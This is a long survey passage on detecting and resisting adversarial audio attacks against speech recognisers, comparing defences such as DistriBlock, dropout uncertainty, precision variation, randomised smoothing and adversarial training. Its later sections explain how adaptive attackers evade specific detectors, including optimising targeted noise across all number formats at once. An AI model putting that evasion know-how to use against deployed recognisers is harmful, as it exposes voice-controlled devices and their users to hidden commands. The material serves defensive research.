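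The higher score for quieter attacks is consistent with the idea of competing phrases, because less noise leaves more of the original speech to compete. But the attack also produced its target less accurately under the stricter limit, and a partly successful attack may raise the score for that reason alone. The tests don't separate these causes. Däubener and colleagues wanted the method tested on a recogniser with a large vocabulary.

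#### DistriBlock

Pizarro and colleagues did this in 2024 with DistriBlock, which they tested on seven end-to-end recognisers in four languages. At each step, the detector computes six characteristics of the probability distribution:

- its entropy
- the highest, lowest and median probability of any symbol
- two measures of how much the distribution differs from that of the next step

The last two reflect the gradual changes in natural speech, which the researchers thought adversarial noise might disrupt. The detector summarises each characteristic over the whole recording by its mean, median, minimum or maximum, which gives 24 possible scores.

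Däubener and colleagues' simplest detector fits a bell curve to one of these scores on benign recordings. Other versions combine the votes of three to nine such classifiers. The researchers ranked the candidates by how well they performed on known examples of Carlini and Wagner's attack, so voting requires attack examples, while a single classifier doesn't if its score is chosen in advance. They also trained a small neural network that takes all the scores as input, using only 80 benign recordings and 80 of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples.

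Averaged over the recognisers, the best single scores were the mean of the median probability (an AUROC of 0.9872) and the mean entropy (0.9871). The researchers were surprised that the median worked so well and say they don't yet understand why. In a vocabulary of 1,000 symbols, the median is the probability of a symbol ranked around 500th, which a confident recogniser puts very close to zero. Perhaps an attack spreads a little probability even to very unlikely symbols. Comparing successive steps worked less well, with an AUROC of at most 0.92 for the mean of either measure.

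The table gives the AUROC of the bell-curve classifier based on the median. Each test used 100 benign recordings of up to five seconds and 100 adversarial examples. In the second column, only the benign recordings have added background noise and room echo. The attacks in the last three columns are untargeted. The genetic attack searches for harmful changes by trial and error, and the Kenansville attack removes the weakest frequencies from the speech.

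| Recogniser | Carlini and Wagner | The same, noisy benign audio | Projected gradient descent | Genetic | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, attention-based | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| English, attention-based | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| English, attention-based, with language model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Mandarin, CTC | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
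| German, CTC | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Mandarin, transformer | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| English, transformer with language model | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Targeted attacks are easy to separate from clean speech in all four languages. The detector also averaged 0.99 on the psychoacoustic attack, which isn't in the table, so it worked even when the noise was hidden from listeners. The table doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the recognisers also differ in design, training data and vocabulary.

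The genetic attack was barely detectable, and on two English recognisers detection using the score was no better than guessing. Pizarro and colleagues suggest that this is because the attack changes too little of the transcript. Its WER, measured against the transcript of the original recording, was between 18% and 44%, while projected gradient descent reached at least 90% on every recogniser. An untargeted attack also has no chosen phrase that the recogniser must favour over the original speech throughout the recording, so the conjecture about competing phrases gives less reason to expect unusual scores.

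The neural network had the same average AUROC as the median on Carlini and Wagner's attack (0.99) and a higher one on the genetic attack (0.69). However, it did no better than chance against projected gradient descent on the German recogniser and the English transformer. A classifier trained on one attack may therefore miss a different one, even if both use gradients.

With thresholds aimed at no more than 1% false alarms, the median classifier averaged 91.6% accuracy on targeted attacks across clean and noisy speech, which implies it caught about 84% of them. Its accuracy ranged from 81.3% on the smaller English recogniser with a language model to 98.0% on the other two English recognisers. The neural network averaged 92.6%, compared with 86.7% for temporal dependency and 85.0% for noise flooding. But on the Mandarin CTC recogniser, temporal dependency reached 96.8%, while no version of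 DistriBlock exceeded 90.8%. On the Mandarin transformer, noise flooding was slightly ahead of DistriBlock.

The best score also depends on the recogniser. On the smaller English recogniser with a language model, where the median did worst, mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.99 in a separate comparison, but the mean of the lowest probability had only 0.73. A defender can choose the best score for a particular system only by testing the scores on known attacks. A threshold set for one recogniser won't carry over to another either. The vocabularies ranged from 32 to 21,128 symbols, so the highest possible entropy ranged from 3.5 to 10.0.

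DistriBlock adds very little computing time compared with detectors that run the recogniser again. On a data-centre graphics processor, its neural-network version added about 0.02 seconds per recording to an average transcription time of 0.40 seconds. In 2026, Pizarro and colleagues combined mean entropy with their comparison of transcripts at different numerical precisions to make the detector harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

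### Uncertain networks

Other detectors make part of the network random, run it repeatedly on the same audio and measure how much the results vary. Without the added randomness, an ordinary network would give the same probabilities each time.

*Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin, 2020) describes a detector based on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Developers normally disable dropout after training, but the detector keeps it on and transcribes each recording 50 times. It then finds the transcript with the smallest average edit distance to the others and records the distance from each of the 50 to that transcript. For benign speech, most of these distances should be small. A trained classifier uses their average and three measures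 of the distribution's spread and shape to decide whether the recording is an attack.

On DeepSpeech, the detector had an accuracy of 96.5% against Carlini and Wagner's attack and 92.0% against a psychoacoustic one. The 96.5% was achieved with dropout switching off 10% of the neurons. At 5%, the rate used in training, accuracy against the same attack was only 76.7%. The researchers also made adversarial examples with dropout switched on, to help them evade the detector, and accuracy fell to 88.5%.

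Jayashankar and colleagues also tried entropy on the same recogniser. In this preliminary comparison, entropy had an AUROC of 0.81 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, while dropout had 0.92 but needed 50 transcriptions per recording. Entropy's score is far below the 0.99 that DistriBlock achieved on newer recognisers, so entropy may not work equally well on every system.

Bayesian neural networks replace fixed weights with probability distributions and draw new weights for each run. Däubener and colleagues compared one with an ordinary network, a dropout network and a group of five separately trained networks. Using entropy to detect attacks worked as well with the ordinary network (AUROC 0.989) as with the Bayesian one (0.988). Measuring how much the Bayesian network's predictions varied between draws gave an AUROC of only 0.667. Randomness made the attack less effective, since the transcripts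 matched the target words less closely, but it did not clearly improve detection.

Yang, Ahmed and colleagues at Amazon reported more benefit in *Mitigating Closed-model Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Modeling* (2022). They added a single Bayesian layer to each of three end-to-end recognisers, reasoning that random weights should enlarge the difference between the network's outputs for benign and adversarial audio. They then used a statistical distance between these output distributions to detect attacks. The black-box attacks made up to 10,000 queries to the recogniser and detector together.

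Against untargeted attacks, the AUROC was 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.80 to 0.83 for temporal dependency. The paper also reports 5.2% to 6.2% false positives and 2.3% to 3.2% false negatives, but these can't be error rates in the usual sense. A detector with a 6.2% false positive rate and a 2.3% false negative rate must have an AUROC of at least 0.916, but the paper reports 0.901 for the recogniser with those figures. If the percentages are shares of all the test recordings, the actual false positive rate could be considerably higher.

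### Scanning the hidden layers

*Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* examines activations, the outputs of individual neurons, in a hidden layer of the network. An attack might make neurons more active than usual as a group, even if no single neuron's activation looks unusual.

The detector first stores the activations for several hundred benign recordings. For each neuron, it then calculates the share of those recordings that produced an activation at least as high as the new recording does. This share is the neuron's p-value, and a small one means unusually high activity. After sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, the detector computes

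$$F = \max_k \; k \,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha_k}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value, considering only values below 0.5. The score is high if many neurons have small p-values. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would give a score of about 368. If 200 neurons had p-values of 0.05 or less, where chance would produce about 50, the score would be at least 599.

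On one layer of DeepSpeech, this method separated Carlini and Wagner's attack from benign speech with an AUROC of 0.973 on Common Voice and 0.982 on LibriSpeech. Three other layers gave 0.16 to 0.90 on Common Voice and 0.04 to 0.57 on LibriSpeech. In the layer that gave 0.04, adversarial examples almost always looked less anomalous than benign speech. Reversing the detector's decision would work very well there, but a defender couldn't know which layers to reverse without testing known attacks. This weakens the method's main advantage, that it learns only from benign recordings.

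The best layer of Lingvo, the attention-based recogniser, reached only 0.755 against a psychoacoustic attack, and the other three layers were close to chance. Since both the recogniser and the attack differed from those in the DeepSpeech tests, it isn't clear which caused the drop.

### What the defender needs access to

The operator of a recogniser can see and change everything in it, but a customer who sends audio to a cloud service may receive only text. Each of these detectors requires more than that:

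| Detector | Access needed | Extra work for each recording |
|---|---|---|
| Logit noising | Read the logits and change them before decoding | Decode four more times |
| Entropy or DistriBlock | Read the probability of every symbol at every step | A short calculation |
| Dropout | Switch on dropout inside the network | Transcribe 50 times |
| Bayesian layer | Add a layer to the network and train it | Draw random weights repeatedly |
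| Activation scan | Read the activations of a hidden layer | Compare them with stored benign activations |

A finished transcript can't replace the recogniser's internal scores. "Open the door" reads the same whether the recogniser scored its letters far above the alternatives or only slightly above them. A customer who has only the transcript also can't add noise between the acoustic model and the decoder.

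A confidence figure for the winning symbol wouldn't be enough either, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. If the winner has a probability of 0.6 and a single rival has the other 0.4, the entropy is 0.67, but if 40 rivals have 0.01 each, it is 2.15. The service would have to return the whole distribution for every step, or run the detector itself and return a warning with the text. If it does neither, a customer can still compare the transcript with one from an altered copy of the audio or from a second service.

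## Defences that change how the transcript is produced

Comparing transcripts or inspecting scores can detect an attack, but the user still gets either the attacked transcript or nothing. Other back-end defences change the transcript by altering the recogniser's arithmetic, combining several transcripts into one, retraining the acoustic model or rewriting the finished text. Some of these might recover the speaker's words, but not every test reports the WER against the correct transcript, which would show whether they did.

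### Varying the numerical precision

A neural network rounds every number it works with. Part of each stored number, the exponent, sets its rough size, and another part, the fraction, sets how finely the format can separate neighbouring values. Three formats are common:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | 1.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.29999995 |
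| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1.29980 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.29688 |

The 16-bit formats save memory and time. Rounding differences build up over the many calculations that produce a transcript, so the same network gives slightly different scores in each format.

Pizarro and colleagues expected these differences to affect adversarial examples more than ordinary speech. Their defence, Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP), picks one of the three formats at random for each recording and needs no retraining. They don't test why it works. One possible reason is that the highest logit leads only narrowly under attack, as Park and colleagues found, so small changes in the scores can change which one is highest.

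They trained four kinds of recogniser on English audiobooks: a CTC model, an attention-based model with recurrent layers (seq2seq), a transformer with a separate language model, and Whisper. They also trained CTC and seq2seq models on German recordings. Each model had a separate version for each format, 18 in all. For each English version, they computed 100 adversarial examples with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 100 with a psychoacoustic attack. For each German version, they computed 100 with Carlini and Wagner's attack only.

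#### The effect on ordinary speech

On clean English recordings, random precision changed the WER by at most 0.02 percentage points in ten of the twelve versions. The WER changed more in the other two, both seq2seq models. For the one trained in FP16, the WER rose from 2.92% in FP16 to 5.75% in BF16, and the SER rose from 31.95% to 59.39%. Its WER averaged 3.84% with random precision.

Pizarro and colleagues conclude that changing the format doesn't degrade ordinary recognition. That holds for most of their models but not for this one, so an operator would need to test a recogniser in every format before relying on the method.

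#### How many attacks still succeed

The results for the CTC model trained in FP32, under Carlini and Wagner's attack, show what random precision achieves. The attacker computed all the examples in FP32:

| Format used for transcription | WER to the target | SER to the target | Exact target phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| FP16 | 6.38% | 28% | 72% |
| BF16 | 25.72% | 83% | 17% |
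| Random | 10.93% | 38.9% | about 61% |

Random precision therefore stopped fewer than 40% of attacks from producing the whole target phrase. Roughly one draw in three uses the attacker's own format, in which every attack on this model worked, so about a third of attacks would succeed even if the other formats stopped them all. The English seq2seq model trained in FP16 came close to that limit, with 33.8% of Carlini and Wagner's examples still producing the exact phrase. On the Whisper model trained in FP16, 72.5% did.

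An attacker can also replay the same recording. If it works in only one of the three formats, a single attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, and five attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success.

On the transformer, 85% to 88% of the psychoacoustic examples still produced the exact phrase under random precision, compared with 45% to 69% of Carlini and Wagner's. Loudness may explain the difference, because changing the precision seems to work best against the quietest noise. Pizarro and colleagues measured the noise by its segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the speech with that of the noise in short frames and averages the results. By this measure, the psychoacoustic noise on the transformer was 3 to 4 decibels louder than Carlini and Wagner's, although masking should make it harder to hear. On the CTC models it was slightly quieter, and the psychoacoustic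 examples produced the phrase slightly less often than Carlini and Wagner's.

#### Are the spoken words recovered?

The attack tables give error rates only against the target phrase, so they don't show whether the defence recovered the speaker's words. Recovery looks unlikely for the CTC model, because even its BF16 transcripts kept most of the attacker's words. For example, if the target phrase was "open the front door now", a user who said "please call my sister tonight" might get "open the front bore now".

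Whisper's transcripts moved much further from the target. Their WER against the target was 92.63% when the version trained in BF16 ran in FP16. The transcripts could contain the spoken words or text that matched neither the speech nor the target.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence about recovering the spoken words. It tests a defence called "PVP Vote" on a small Whisper model. The name suggests a vote among transcripts at different precisions, though the paper classes it as input preprocessing. The defence barely changed the WER on benign audio, which rose from 4.75% to 4.80%. Under projected gradient descent, it lowered the WER against the true transcript from 61.1% to 45.6%, but under a related attack that adds momentum to the steps, it lowered it only from 77.7% to 76.1%. Both attacks were computed on the undefended model. If this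 is the same method, it recovers few of the spoken words even when the attacker has not allowed for it.

### Precision as a detector

PVP can also flag attacks. The detector transcribes each recording in all $K$ formats and averages the WER over every pair of transcripts:

$$D(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{WER}(T_i, T_j)$$

Here $T_i$ is the transcript in format $i$. Suppose two formats give "open the front door now" and the third gives "open a front bore now". The three pairs have WERs of 0, 40% and 40%, which average to a score of 26.7%. The detector flags a recording if its score is improbable under a bell curve fitted to the scores of benign recordings.

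Pizarro and colleagues compared this detector with noise flooding, temporal dependency and DistriBlock. For each English model, they used 200 benign recordings and 200 adversarial examples, half from each attack. The table gives the range of AUROC over the three versions of each model:

| Recogniser | PVP | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency | DistriBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0.91–0.95 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.99 |
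| seq2seq | 0.91–0.98 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Transformer | 0.75–0.78 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.77–0.86 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |
| All twelve versions | 0.75–0.98 | 0.70–0.91 | 0.81–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |

DistriBlock is the most consistent, with the highest or joint highest AUROC on nine of the twelve versions. PVP beat it only on the seq2seq model trained in BF16, and was the weakest of the four on the transformer. Temporal dependency failed on utterances of one or two words, which the researchers had to leave out, so its figures probably overstate its performance. The comparison doesn't include detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate.

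#### Why PVP's AUROC varies so much

An attack that produces the same text in all three formats gets a score of zero, just like most benign speech. If a share $s$ of attacks survives in every format and all benign scores are zero, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx (1-s) + \frac{s}{2} = 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

because the surviving attacks tie with the benign recordings, and a tie counts as half. No more attacks can produce the exact target in all three formats than do so in the least favourable one, which gives an upper limit for $s$. Using this limit, the formula comes close to the published figures:

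| Model and attack | Upper limit for $s$ | AUROC from the formula | AUROC reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC-FP32, Carlini and Wagner | 17% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| CTC-BF16, Carlini and Wagner | 30% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Whisper-FP16, Carlini and Wagner | 57% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Transformer-FP32, psychoacoustic | 71% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detector therefore seems to miss about 70% of psychoacoustic attacks on this transformer, and no threshold can catch them because their transcripts match. Pizarro and colleagues suggest that PVP does worse on the transformer and Whisper because of their large-scale pretraining and built-in use of mixed precision.

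Combining PVP's score with mean entropy improves detection. On the German CTC models, PVP alone had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94 and DistriBlock 0.95 to 0.96, while the combined detector reached 0.98 to 0.99.

#### Cost and access

PVP runs the recogniser only three times. With a CTC model running on a data-centre graphics processor, PVP took 0.08 seconds per recording, compared with 7.36 seconds for noise flooding.

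To use PVP, an operator must be able to set the number format but doesn't need the logits, token probabilities or attack examples. That suits a company that runs a packaged recogniser on its own hardware, but a cloud customer who can't choose the format can't use PVP. An attacker who computes the noise for all three formats at once can defeat PVP both as a detector and as a way of blocking the target phrase.

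### Adding noise and voting on the words

Randomised smoothing comes from image classification. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_k \; \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = k\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $k$ is a possible answer and $\varepsilon$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, noisy copies of the original and attacked inputs look almost alike, so the vote should be the same for both.

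Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no sentence could win a majority vote. They voted on words instead, using ROVER, a program that NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the output of several recognisers. ROVER lines up the transcripts and chooses the most common word at each position. From "lock a door", "log the door" and "lock the drawer", it would produce the correct sentence, "lock the door", even though each transcript contains an error.

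Olivier and Raj's defence adds noise at the front end and chooses its final transcript by vote at the back end. Averaging the logits before decoding would avoid the need to align text, but they worried that an attack could dominate the average by producing very large logits in a few noisy copies.

The noise has to be loud, about 10 to 14 decibels below the speech at their lower setting and 7 to 11 at the higher one. It does serious damage unless the defender compensates for it. Without added noise, their DeepSpeech 2 model had a WER of 9.7% on benign audio, which changed as follows:

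| Treatment | WER, lower noise | WER, higher noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 27% | 63% |
| Noise, vote among 16 transcripts | 20% | 50% |
| Noise, speech enhancement, vote | 14% | 26% |
| Noise, recogniser fine-tuned on noisy speech, vote | 9% | 12% |

Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning, and voting alone isn't enough. Doubling the number of transcripts from 16 to 32 brought no further gain. The recogniser can process the 16 copies as one batch, but ROVER's running time grows faster than the number of transcripts, and using more than 50 is impractical.

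#### Results under attack

Olivier and Raj gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. Under untargeted projected gradient descent attacks, the defence lowered the WER against the true transcript by 20 to 50 points when the attacker's noise was at least 20 decibels below the speech. With noise 25 decibels below the speech, the undefended recogniser had a WER of 100%, so even a 50-point reduction would leave about one error for every two spoken words.

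The results for Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack need more careful reading:

| Defence | Benign WER | WER to the truth | WER to the target | Speech above attack noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 100% | 0% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 100% | 3% | 16 dB |
| Lower noise, fine-tuned | 11% | 100% | 8% | 14 dB |
| Lower noise, enhancement | 17% | 100% | 4% | 10 dB |
| Higher noise, fine-tuned | 14% | 100% | 6% | 8 dB |
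| Higher noise, enhancement | 31% | 100% | 6% | 5 dB |

Every defence failed by word error rate, since the speaker's words were lost each time and the attacker's phrase was transcribed almost intact. But this version of the attack has no noise limit and keeps going until it works, so how loud the noise had to become is more informative. Against the fine-tuned system with higher noise, the gap between speech and attack noise shrank from 27 to 8 decibels, a roughly ninefold increase in the noise's amplitude. Olivier and Raj say that people would typically struggle to hear noise more than 20 to 25 decibels below the speech, so this attack would be plainly audible, and someone might notice it unless the target was an unattended smart speaker.

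#### A guarantee, and how far it reaches

Smoothing also allows a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the transcript of a randomly noisy copy stays within some chosen WER of a sentence with probability $p$, and $p$ is more than one half. Olivier and Raj prove that the probability stays above one half after any attack whose total size $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\big) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

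where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution. For $p = 0.9$, $R$ is about $1.28\sigma$. Spread over the 32,000 samples of a two-second command, that is about $0.007\sigma$ per sample, or 43 decibels quieter than the defender's own noise. Since that noise is itself at least 7 decibels below the speech, the guarantee covers only attacks about 50 decibels or more below the speech. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the undefended recogniser was more than 20 decibels louder. Checking even this limited guarantee takes thousands of transcriptions per recording, so in practice the evidence for smoothing is its measured performance.

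### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training changes the acoustic model itself. The developer repeatedly computes attacks on the current model and trains it to transcribe them correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J\big(f(x+\delta,\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum finds the change to the audio, within the noise limit $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss $J$ on the true transcript $y$. The outer minimum adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. Unlike training a detector, this directly rewards recovering the spoken words.

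Full adversarial training of a recogniser tends not to converge, so Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on seven-step attacks. They also tried a denoiser, a separate network that cleans the waveform before recognition. The table shows their results against a 500-step targeted attack by an attacker who knew the defence. All the defended systems also add faint random noise.

| Defence | Benign WER | WER to the truth | WER to the target |
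|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.53% | 97.81% | 40.71% |
| Denoiser | 4.63% | 94.05% | 55.40% |
| Fine-tuned recogniser | 4.97% | 68.84% | 91.07% |
| Denoiser and recogniser fine-tuned together | 5.17% | 62.36% | 97.94% |
| Denoiser fine-tuned, recogniser unchanged | 5.70% | 25.40% | 100.05% |

Fine-tuning the recogniser alone kept nearly all of the attacker's phrase out of the transcript but lost most of the user's words. The system that recovered the most speech left the recogniser unchanged and trained only the denoiser, which works at the front end. In this experiment, at least, adversarial training was less effective at the back end than at the front end.

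The fine-tuning did not protect the recogniser against much larger changes to the audio. It used sample changes of at most 0.02, and the attack in the table stayed within 0.01. When the attacker could change samples by up to 0.1, which is easy to hear, the fine-tuned recogniser reproduced the attacker's phrase slightly more accurately than the undefended one, with a WER to the target of 10.03% compared with 16.47%.

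#### Training against the attacks most likely to come

Many companies fine-tune a public model such as Whisper and keep their own version private. An attacker can compute noise on the public model and hope that it transfers. *TransferBreaker* measured this with untargeted attacks on four recognisers in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, with noise at least 27 decibels below the speech:

| Training | WER on benign audio | WER to the truth under attack |
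|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

TransferBreaker's main idea is to compute many of the training attacks on the fixed public model, where the attacker would compute them. For small changes, the two kinds of training minimise approximately

$$\text{standard:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_t + \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_t\rVert_q\big] \qquad \text{public model:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_t + \epsilon\,\langle\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_t,\, u_b(x)\rangle\big]$$

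where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the private model's loss, its gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_t$ measures how fast the loss rises as the audio changes, and $u_b(x)$ is the direction of change that most harms the public model. Standard training tries to make the private model insensitive in every direction. Training on the public model's attacks concentrates on one direction, an easier task that costs less accuracy on ordinary speech.

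In the full method, half of the training attacks use gradients from both models, to prepare the defence for attackers who build their own copy of the defended system. The method also adds a further penalty that keeps the private model's internal representation of attacked speech close to the public model's representation of the clean recording.

This is strong evidence of recovery, since the WER under attack is only about nine points above the WER on benign audio. But the defence also adds 2.5 errors per hundred words for every user. If all recordings are equally long, it reduces the total number of word errors only when more than about 3.7% of recordings are attacks. A company that fears rare but serious attacks might still accept the extra errors.

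#### Attacks the training didn't include

Adversarial training depends on the training attacks resembling the real ones. In tests by Liao and colleagues, it lowered the small Whisper model's WER against the true transcript under projected gradient descent from 61.1% to 8.7%, close to the defended model's 5.7% on benign audio. Against Muting Whisper, an attack meant to make the recogniser output nothing, it lowered the WER from 99.5% to 6.1%.

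They then tried an attack that adds no noise to the waveform. It converts the speech into the internal features of another speech network, changes those features slightly, and rebuilds the audio with a vocoder. The adversarially trained model had a WER of 71.3%, barely better than the undefended model's 75.4%. Some of these errors may come from the vocoder itself, because the main results include no test of speech rebuilt without an attack. Even so, a recogniser that seems almost immune to one kind of attack can seem almost defenceless against another.

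### Attacking the recording again

The system in *Adversarials−1 in Speech Recognition* (Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer, 2020) attacks every incoming recording and measures how much the sound has to change. A classifier trained on six measures of the difference, three on the waveform and three on the MFCCs, then separates benign recordings from those that had already been attacked.

The experiments used a version of DeepSpeech trained on single spoken words and tested it on ten words, including "left", "stop" and "yes". When the defender used a black-box attack and a decision tree classifier, the system detected 99.9% of adversarial examples and falsely flagged 0.2% of benign recordings. When both the attacker and the defender used Carlini and Wagner's attack instead, the detection rate rounded to 100.0%, but the system falsely flagged 5.8% of benign recordings.

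To recover the spoken word, the defender attacks a flagged recording again, ten times for each of the ten possible words. After each attack, the classifier guesses which word was originally spoken, and a majority vote over the 100 guesses decides the result. The guesses mostly agree when the defender's target is the word the person said. For recordings of "left", 94.8% of the guesses were right when the defender targeted "left", but the guesses were spread almost evenly over all ten words when the target was "down".

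This restored the right word for 67.6% of the adversarial examples when the classifier compared each example with its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. The decision tree, which was better at detection, restored only 33.6%. The higher rate is far better than chance, but a device that acted on the result would still carry out the wrong command almost one time in three. Rejecting the recording and asking the user to repeat it would often be safer.

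Both results come from favourable conditions. The researchers trained and tested the classifiers on the same two attacks. They also made many samples from each original recording and split the samples at random, so versions of one recording probably appeared in both the training and the test data. Scaling up is also a problem, because ten words already require 100 internal attacks and a recogniser for free speech would have to consider an enormous number of possible sentences. Worzyk and colleagues suggest trying random words until the guesses agree, but they didn't test this.

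### Correcting the finished transcript

A language model could also edit the transcript after the recogniser finishes. This would not require access to the acoustic model, so even customers of a cloud speech service could do it. There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of a language model correcting transcripts of adversarial audio. The existing research deals with ordinary recognition errors.

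Language-model correction has mixed results even there. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey of correction methods, describes one experiment in which a large language model was given instructions, ten examples and the recogniser's best transcript, and its corrections raised the WER. Other methods did better by giving the model several candidate transcripts, sometimes from two recognisers. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction* (2025), which covers people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech less distinct, cites earlier findings that language models may "correct" accurate transcripts. The editor in *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tries to avoid this by keeping the passages to which it assigns high confidence and rewriting only the uncertain ones.

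Adversarial audio is harder to correct than unclear speech. If a user says "please call my sister tonight" and an untargeted attack produces "please call my mister tonight", a language model could probably repair the sentence. If a targeted attack produces "open the front door now", the text contains no mistake to correct and no trace of the original words. Correction could even complete the attack. If another defence has changed the target phrase to "open the front bore now", the most natural correction is "open the front door now".

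A corrector that sees several candidate transcripts has more information, because a lower-ranked one may contain the words actually spoken. It is an open question whether any candidate still does after a strong attack. Context can also help inside the recogniser. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearing the Unspoken* that untargeted attacks made for CTC models barely affected a small Whisper model. One reason they suggest is that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to override a corrupted stretch of sound, but they didn't test this separately from the effects of Whisper's different training and input features.

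## Attackers who know the defence

Most of the detection rates given so far are for attacks whose noise was computed for an undefended recogniser. The attackers were not trying to evade a detector, so they had no reason to keep transcripts consistent or scores normal. A detector that catches 99% of these attacks could still miss attacks designed to evade it.

An adaptive attacker includes the detector in the attack's objective and searches for audio that both produces the target phrase and passes the check. The strength of the defence then depends on whether such audio exists and how loud its noise has to be. *WaveGuard* describes tests against attackers unaware of the defence as showing only bare-minimum security. It cites image recognition, where researchers defeated many defences that altered the input by designing attacks specifically for them.

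An adaptive test can also be too weak. Temporal dependency detection compares the transcript of part of a recording with that of the whole. Yang and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew about the comparison but prepared for only one place where the recording might be cut. A later attack was designed to handle several possible cuts at once. According to *WaveGuard*, this attack fooled the detector every time with little extra noise, and the attack's designers judged the original adaptive tests incomplete. Pizarro and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Hongting Zhang and others, whose adversarial examples evaded the detector by preserving the patterns over time that it checks.

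### Steps that have no gradient

Detectors that compare transcripts seem to have built-in protection against attacks like Carlini and Wagner's, which depend on gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change to each sample of the waveform would raise or lower some quantity. The WER between the two transcripts has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to one sample usually changes no words and leaves the WER exactly the same. When a word does change, the WER jumps. The attacker can't learn from either result which way to adjust the sound.

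Pizarro and colleagues make this point about precision comparison. Because their detector computes its score after decoding, an attacker can't optimise the score directly.

The WER score has no gradient, but the attacker doesn't need to optimise it directly. An attack that produces its target phrase in all three number formats already scores zero, so the attacker can instead minimise the original attack's loss, which has a gradient, in all three formats at once. An ordinary request may score higher than such an attack. If two formats give "please call my sister tonight" and the third gives "please call my mister tonight", the average WER over the three pairs is 13.3%, and the defence treats the request as more suspicious than the attack.

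In *WaveGuard*'s detectors, altering the audio can also obstruct attackers. Rounding a waveform to 64 levels, for instance, gives the same result for many slightly different inputs. Attackers can again calculate the gradient from a smoother approximation of the alteration. *WaveGuard* reports that a crude approximation was enough to defeat rounding and filtering, but failed against the two alterations that rebuild the speech from a compressed description, which required a much closer approximation. Testing only the crude approximation would have overestimated the latter two defences.

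Detectors that use the recogniser's internal scores don't pose even this obstacle to an attacker, because entropy changes smoothly with the audio. The attacker can add a penalty for any score that differs from the benign average.

### Precision comparison and DistriBlock

In March 2026, Pizarro and colleagues tested their own detectors against attackers who knew about them, using three German CTC models and 100 recordings. The detectors were precision comparison, DistriBlock and two combinations. One combines the precision score with the mean entropy of the recogniser's output, and the other measures mean entropy separately in each of the three number formats.

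Every adaptive attack produced its target phrase exactly, so the SER to the target was 0. The table gives the range across the three models. The last column is the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which was 19.0 to 20.0 decibels for the ordinary attacks.

| Detector | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | Speech relative to noise, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision comparison | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
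| DistriBlock | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| Precision score and entropy | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
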